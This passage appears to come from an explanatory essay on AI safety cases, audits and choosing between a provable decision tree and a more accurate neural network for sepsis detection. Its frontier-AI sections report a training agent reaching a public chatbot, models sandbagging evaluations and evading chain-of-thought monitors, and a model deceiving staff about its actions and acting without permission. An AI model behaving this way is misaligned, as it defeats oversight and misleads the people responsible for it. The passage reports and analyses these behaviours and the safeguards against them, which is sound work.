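Developers of frontier models have far less settled practice to follow. Many of them, and many of their critics, want to borrow the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case begins with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence.

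An invented developer might make this case before it trains an AI agent:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will not harm outsiders during training | It can't reach them, and staff will stop it quickly if it does | The two claims below |
| The agent has no route to the internet | The cluster's only outside connections go through a filter that blocks them | A complete list of connections, and three weeks of failed attacks by a red team |
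| Staff will stop an escape within ten minutes | A monitor spots the attempt and pauses the run | The monitor caught 57 of 60 planted attempts, and every practice run stopped in time |

A reviewer can challenge each line separately. The red team may have missed a route. The 57 catches support a detection rate above about 87 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for attempts like the planted ones. Someone who can defeat the filter may also know how to avoid the monitor.

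According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got through a gap in the company's restrictions on 20 September 2026 and reached a public chatbot. The monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A safety case might not have prevented this, but it would have required the company to state how quickly it expected to react, and an auditor could have compared that figure with the result of a drill.

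*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first kind is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer use it once models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

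*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Its proposal applies to companies that develop frontier models, not to those that build products on them. A hospital that bought a medical chatbot would therefore need its own argument that the chatbot is safe enough for its patients.

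In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings new complexity, and it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

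The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the main recommendations:

- Developers should clean their training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating.
- They should track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels that block further progress.
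- The programs that grade a model should not see its written reasoning. A model that loses marks for what it writes there may learn to hide it.
- Red teams should use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, the closed environment the model runs in.
- Staff should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and a monitor should be able to pause a run automatically.

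An outsider could check several of these, which is more than most earlier promises allowed. But the guidelines apply only to training by reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the company still writes and judges its own safety cases.

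### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, before it published the guidelines. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI therefore couldn't argue that the model was unable to do serious harm, and had to rely on controls and the model's good behaviour.

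One of the main controls is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote there better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. The system card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", The Stack reported.

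OpenAI also reported better results for Astra's behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, and stressed that the worrying results came mostly from tests where people had instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

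The two findings can't be weighed separately if the flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. Astra's 40 flags mean 50 cases of misbehaviour if the monitor still catches 80 per cent, but 100, as many as Sol, if it now catches only 40 per cent. A reviewer would want to know how many of the flags were based on actions, such as deleting a file, that a model can't hide by writing less.

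Even a perfect result in this simulation would have been limited evidence. By the rule of three, 54,000 random tasks without a serious failure would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 18,000, with 95% confidence. Outside users are also likely to make different requests than OpenAI's own engineers do.

Several outside experts objected for another reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about rivals taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

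### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The company's November account cites this decision as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet safety standards. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. She said it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the interview at length.

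An improvement may have been part of the cause. Mint reports that OpenAI had reduced "laziness", the tendency to give up on hard tasks, and had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

In both decisions, OpenAI compared the new model with the one before it. Astra behaved better than Sol, and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than Astra. Comparing consecutive models is a reasonable test for a fault in the latest round of training, but it doesn't establish that either model is safe enough. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by 50 per cent.

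The second decision is better evidence about OpenAI's process than the first, since internal tests stopped a product that the company had planned to sell. The company may not have given up much, though. It hopes to train new versions from the same base model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal business because users would not have liked the model. A model that users loved but that failed the same checks would be a harder test.

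David Robinson, the lead writer of the Astra system card, later resigned and wrote that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his argument that rules and laws won't be enough without a change of culture. Robinson's criticism matters to a regulator deciding how far to rely on documents that a company writes about itself, though it doesn't show that any number in the card is wrong.

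### Independent audits

Some lawmakers want outsiders to check these documents. Existing audit laws mostly concern narrower systems. New York City, for example, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.75. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

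California's law on frontier AI relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match this law and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The framework covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal use only when a model might get around the company's oversight. SB 315 in Illinois goes further than California's law by providing for independent audits of frontier developers.

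An auditor under such a law can't certify that a frontier model is safe, because there is no proof to check and no agreed specification. There are still useful things to establish:

- Whether the model in use is the same file that the developer tested, with the same safeguards switched on.
- Whether the developer chose its passing scores before it saw the results.
- Whether the results can be repeated on new test cases that the developer hasn't seen.
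- How many planted violations the monitors catch, and how long staff take to respond.
- Whether the incident records are complete, judging by a random sample of the original transcripts.

For the last check, an auditor might read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the monitor had passed. If none contained serious misbehaviour, then probably fewer than 1 per cent of all the transcripts it passed contain serious misbehaviour that the auditor could recognise. The auditor also needs to know that nobody has deleted any transcripts, so the unalterable records OpenAI recommends would be very useful here.

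The Federal Reserve has a useful standard for the people who do this work at banks. It wants "effective challenge" from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get changes made. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace may meet only the first condition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to set up their own safety standards organisation by early 2027, according to thezvi.

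OpenAI's latest proposal would expand the role of auditors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, says the proposal would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these requirements.

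The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. But perplexity also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, and another splits it into 150 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, they predict the passage equally well, because 100 tokens at 3 bits each and 150 tokens at 2 bits each both total 300 bits.

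Pachocki accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but InfoCom reports that they come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. If the companies gave an auditor access to their models' probabilities, the auditor could fix part of this by running every model on the same secret text and counting bits for the whole passage.

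## Deciding which model to deploy

If both of the hospital's sepsis models met every legal requirement, the hospital would still have to choose between them. It can start by estimating how many cases each model would miss per year on average, including years when something goes badly wrong.

### The break-even point

In an ordinary year the tree misses 400 of the 2,000 sepsis cases and the network misses 240. Suppose the network also has a fault that testing didn't reveal. A new blood test pushes an input outside the range in the training records, and from then on the network gives every patient a low score. Over a full year it would miss all 2,000 cases. The analysts have proved that the tree raises the alarm for every patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, so it can't fail this way, and we assume it would still miss 400 cases.

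If p is the yearly chance of such a failure, the network's average number of misses per year is

(1 − p) × 240 + p × 2,000

This stays below 400 as long as p is below 160/1,760, or about 9 per cent. By this measure, the hospital should choose the network if it expects a total failure less often than once in 11 years.

The assumptions favour the tree. Few faults would make the network miss every case, and if the failing network missed 1,000 cases instead of 2,000, the break-even chance would be 21 per cent. A total failure would also be hard to overlook. The hospital sees five or six sepsis cases a day, and a network that normally misses 12 per cent of them has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of missing five in a row. Most of the delay in detecting it would come from confirming the diagnoses and getting someone to read the figures.

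Suppose staff notice the failure after one month, and the hospital goes back to the tree. If the failure begins on 1 January, the network misses about 167 cases that month and the tree misses about 367 in the rest of the year, for a combined total of about 533. The break-even chance rises to about 55 per cent.

| Time until the hospital returns to the tree | Misses in the failing year | Break-even yearly chance of failure |
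|---|---|---|
| One week | 431 | 84% |
| One month | 533 | 55% |
| Three months | 800 | 29% |
| Six months | 1,200 | 17% |
| A year or more | 2,000 | 9% |

A hospital that has a good monitor and can quickly switch back to the tree can therefore accept a network it knows much less about. But it shouldn't take the one-month figure for granted. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. The hospital could test the figure by feeding its monitor a simulated failure, without warning the staff, and timing the response.

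### Failures that both models share

The tree's proofs count in its favour only for the failures they exclude. The lactate proof alone would add nothing to the calculation above, because a silent model would also pass it. Only the proof about very ill patients rules out a silent tree.

Some failures would affect both models. If the laboratory's computer started to send lactate values in the wrong units, the tree and the network might both miss some number of cases, M. Let q be the yearly chance of this. The network has fewer expected misses if

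(1 − p − q) × 240 + p × 2,000 + q × M < (1 − p − q) × 400 + p × 400 + q × M

The term q × M appears on both sides, so it cancels out however large M is. Suppose the analysts put the network's total chance of failure at 6 per cent a year, but 5 of those 6 percentage points come from the laboratory's computer. If they wrongly counted all 6 points against the network, they would expect it to save 54 cases a year compared with the tree. If they counted only the 1 point that the tree's proof excludes, they would expect it to save 134 cases a year.

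### When nobody knows the chance of failure

The analysts can't use the rule of three to estimate p from last year's records, because p is the chance that something new happens next year. Other hospitals would be a better source. If 30 of them had each used a similar network for a year without a total failure, the analysts could say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 10 per cent.

Expected misses rise linearly with p, so the calculation should use the average value of p, weighted by how likely the analysts think each value is, rather than the upper limit of 10 per cent. If they had considered every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely before they heard from the 30 hospitals, the average would now be about 3 per cent, which favours the network. A cautious manager might still choose the tree, because the upper limit is just above the break-even point for an unmonitored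 network.

A small doubt can still dominate such an average. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider assessors who are 99 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, they are sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

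This is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Showing that the system fails only once in ten billion uses would make almost no difference unless it also reduced the doubt.

The same reasoning applies to the tree. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that its proof contains a mistake or covers a different file from the one in use, and that in either case the tree would miss everything. Its average number of misses then rises from 400 to 416, and the break-even value of p rises from 9 to 10 per cent.

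The analysts can then carry out a sensitivity analysis, changing each uncertain number within its credible range to see whether the decision changes. From their held-out test, they estimate the network's advantage at between about 60 and 260 cases a year. Without monitoring, the break-even chance is 3.6 per cent at 60 cases and 14 per cent at 260. If the analysts are confident that p lies between 1 and 3 per cent, they can stop there, since the network is the better choice throughout that range. If they think p could be anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent, they have a reason to learn more before they choose.

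### What another test is worth

In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) show how to put a value on testing a model further. They tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 500 patients. Doctors would give more aggressive treatment to anyone with a risk above 2 per cent, which implies that failing to treat one patient who will die is as bad as treating 49 who don't need it. Compared with treating everyone, using the model was worth two extra correctly treated patients per 1,000 decisions. But with so few patients in the test, there was a 24 per cent chance that treating everyone was the better policy.

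The researchers simulated 10,000 versions of the truth that fitted the data and recorded how much better the best policy did than the model in each. On average, knowing the truth would be worth another half a patient per 1,000 decisions, or 400 patients across the more than 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a further study of a given size, which is worth less than knowing the truth because it leaves some doubt.

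The hospital can do a rough version by hand. Suppose its analysts see an 80 per cent chance that the network is sound, with p at 1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a fault that raises p to 30 per cent. The average p is 6.8 per cent, so without monitoring the network would miss about 360 cases a year, and the hospital would choose it. With a perfect test for the fault, the hospital would switch to the tree whenever the network was faulty, and the average would fall to 286 missed cases. The test would therefore prevent up to 74 missed cases a year, and a verifier that finds such faults half the time would prevent about 37.

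With a monitor that catches a failure within a month, even the faulty network would miss only about 328 cases a year on average, fewer than the tree. No test result could then change the choice, though the test might still help the analysts repair the network.

### Trying the network beside the old system

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients, but doctors don't see the predictions. The hospital would keep using the tree during the trial, so if the network is sound, each month the hospital would miss about 13 sepsis cases that the network would have caught.

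*The silent trial* gives an example of what this can reveal. Its researchers had built a model to detect blocked kidneys in babies, and it had an AUROC of 0.90 on earlier records. In the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than chance, so a hospital that had relied on the original test would have deployed a useless model. The patterns in the babies' ages and in which kidney was blocked differed from those in the earlier records, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

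Results from a silent trial can also contribute to a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a British hospital service that hid an AI system's findings from its radiologists, reviewed those findings afterwards, and used the results to prepare its safety documents. But a silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to a model's advice, or reveal a fault that nothing triggered during the trial.

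A staged release can provide some of this evidence while putting fewer people at risk. Aircraft makers already do this in effect. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that nobody can show before certification that a new aircraft will be safe for its whole working life. Regulators only need enough confidence for perhaps the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they add confidence for the next six months with more aircraft.

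Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence a record of safe operation can justify. Whether it can make assessors 95 per cent confident that nothing will go wrong in the next stage, for example, depends on how sure they were at the start that the system has no dangerous fault.

| Length of the next stage, compared with all safe use so far | Confidence needed at the start that there is no fault |
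|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
| The same | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| Ten times | 93% |

If the hospital was 92 per cent sure of its network and ran it on one ward for three months without a total failure, that would support another 15 ward-months of use. Five wards would use these up in three months. Bishop and colleagues find the same effect in growing fleets of self-driving vehicles. In one example, quadrupling production after five years cut the period they could vouch for from 7.2 years to 4.5.

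The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but they differ between a children's ward and a surgical one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies this problem for self-driving vehicles. In its example, a vehicle completes 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure, which supports at least 84 per cent confidence in its safety there. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 90 per cent, and more from that setting would add very little.

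### When average misses are a poor guide

The break-even calculation treats a 1 per cent chance of 1,760 extra misses as no worse than the certainty of about 18. Sadatsafavi and colleagues state that their method also assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker. A hospital may not be risk-neutral, because a year with 2,000 missed cases could destroy its patients' trust. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is nearly 10 per cent.

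The hospital could deal with this by setting a separate limit, such as at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 1,000 misses in a year. An unmonitored network with p at 1 per cent would break that limit. With a reliable one-month monitor, the network would meet it, because the worst year would have 533 misses.

Monitoring doesn't help when a single failure does all the damage. If a program that runs a dam opens the gates by mistake, going back to the old program a month later won't undo the damage. Suppose a better program is worth an extra $1 million a year and a failure would do $10 billion of damage. The better program is worth using only if its chance of failure is below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and no feasible trial could establish that. It would be very hard to find a substitute for a proof that the gates can't open by mistake, though the proof could be about a simple lock on the gates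 rather than the program.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, warning that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative could be too many. The hospital can't use this standard to choose between its models, because both miss hundreds of cases, and so do doctors.

Averages can also hide who bears the losses. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 sepsis cases are in patients on chemotherapy.

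| | Misses among 200 chemotherapy patients | Misses among 1,800 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Network | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Tree for chemotherapy patients, network for others | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The network does much better overall but misses twice as many of the chemotherapy patients, who gain nothing in return. The hospital could avoid this by using the tree for those patients and the network for everyone else, which also gives the lowest total. But it would first have to notice the problem, and its held-out test of 200 sepsis cases would include only about 20 chemotherapy patients. Rudin describes a more extreme case, in which a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated risk score while the company that sold it loses nothing. The company would probably leave the prisoner's loss out of any calculation it made.

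People may also have a right to reasons, however well a model performs on average. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explanations when hospitals share out scarce medical resources. A sepsis alarm mostly brings a patient extra attention, but if the same score decided who got the last intensive-care bed, the patient who lost could reasonably ask why, and fewer missed cases elsewhere would not answer the question. It is better to treat this right as a requirement for the model than as one more factor to weigh. A readable tree could meet the requirement, but the lactate proof could not, because it does not explain the decision about a particular patient.

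### London and Rudin on opaque models

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already depends on treatments it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that hospitals should judge a model by careful tests of how well it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his warning that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models is "simply a lethal prejudice". If the hospital followed that preference, it would miss 160 more cases a year.

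London also reads the asthma example differently from most people. He thinks the model's prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the remedy is to use each model only for the task it was tested on.

Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever sells a black-box model. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She says she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

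The two disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to giving up accuracy, and Rudin's rule applies only when choosing the readable model loses none. The rule wouldn't forbid the hospital's network, because the tree is less accurate. But Rudin would ask whether anyone had tried hard enough to find a better readable model, and the answer could change the decision. If an additive model missed only 250 cases and its builders could prove that it always raises the alarm for very ill patients, the break-even chance for an unmonitored network would fall from 9 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

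Hatherley and colleagues make a different objection to London: an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Experts tend to ignore programs whose workings they can't follow, even when the programs perform well. Suppose nurses act on 90 per cent of the tree's correct alarms but only 75 per cent of the network's. The tree then leads to treatment for 1,440 patients and the network for 1,320. Nurses would have to act on about 82 per cent of the network's correct alarms for it to match the tree.

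This is a good reason to measure how staff respond, but not to assume the answer. London himself proposes trials that would settle the question by comparing such models with existing care and recording what happens to patients. Hatherley and colleagues don't reject opaque models, and they cite a study of citizens' juries that found people less inclined to value explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

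Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between trials and explanations a false dichotomy. An explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. They accept that explanations can be unreliable and that trials remain necessary. They would decide case by case how much accuracy to give up.

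*The Deception of Certainty* raises the concern that opaque results undermine doctors' authority to judge for themselves. A doctor can overrule the tree if she sees that its result depends on a lactate value she knows is wrong, but she can't see whether the network's result depends on that value.

All of this concerns explanations, and a formal proof is not one. The proof that very ill patients always set off the alarm establishes what the tree does, but it does not explain why sepsis raises lactate. So someone who agrees with London that evidence of performance matters most has good reason to value the proof, and to want the same property proved for the network or for a rule added to it.

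### An ordered set of questions

The order of these questions matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Does a model break a condition that nobody may trade away, such as a duty to give reasons or a limit on harm to one group? Drop it if nobody can fix the problem. If no model is left, use neither.
2. Does each remaining model do better than existing practice on recent cases from the place where it will run? Drop any that doesn't. If no model is left, use neither. If one is left, compare it with existing practice from here on.
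3. After a serious search, is there a provable model about as accurate as the capable one? If so, use the provable model.
4. Does the proof exclude any serious failure that the capable model might have? If not, use the capable model.
5. With the best available safeguards, does the capable model have the lower expected harm for every credible value of p, and is its worst remaining outcome tolerable? If so, use the capable model with those safeguards.
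6. If not, use the provable model, or existing practice if no provable model is left. Go back to question 5 if a further test or trial could change its answer.

Deploying neither model also has drawbacks. As London points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make predictions and underestimate what statistical methods can do.

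The sepsis hospital reaches question 5. An alarm that calls a doctor to the bedside probably doesn't require a written reason, and the hospital can use the tree for any group that the network serves badly. Suppose both models beat the doctors' unaided judgement in a silent trial, and a search for a better provable model finds none that comes close to 240 misses. The tree provably raises an alarm for very ill patients, but a simple rule running alongside the network would guarantee the same. With that rule, and a monitor that lets the hospital return to the tree within a month, the tree would have fewer expected misses only if p exceeded 55 per cent. On these assumptions, the hospital should deploy the capable model with safeguards.

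A court that wants to predict re-arrest stops at question 3, provided that both tools do better than its judges. On records from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three-rule list have similar rates of both kinds of error, so the court should prefer the list. It can also check by hand that a longer criminal record never changes the list's prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest". But one rule predicts arrest for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the rule for younger people covers only men. The prediction for a woman with two prior offences therefore changes from "no arrest" at 20 to "arrest" at 21. The court could correct this before using the list, whereas a similar fault in COMPAS's secret formula could stay hidden.

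The original model for detecting blocked kidneys fails at question 2. It scored no better than chance on current patients, and a small provable model is unlikely to do well on its inputs, which are scans. The answer is to use neither and leave the decision to doctors. The repaired model can start again at question 1, but a good AUROC in a silent trial doesn't show that it does better than the doctors, so question 2 would require comparing them directly on the same babies.
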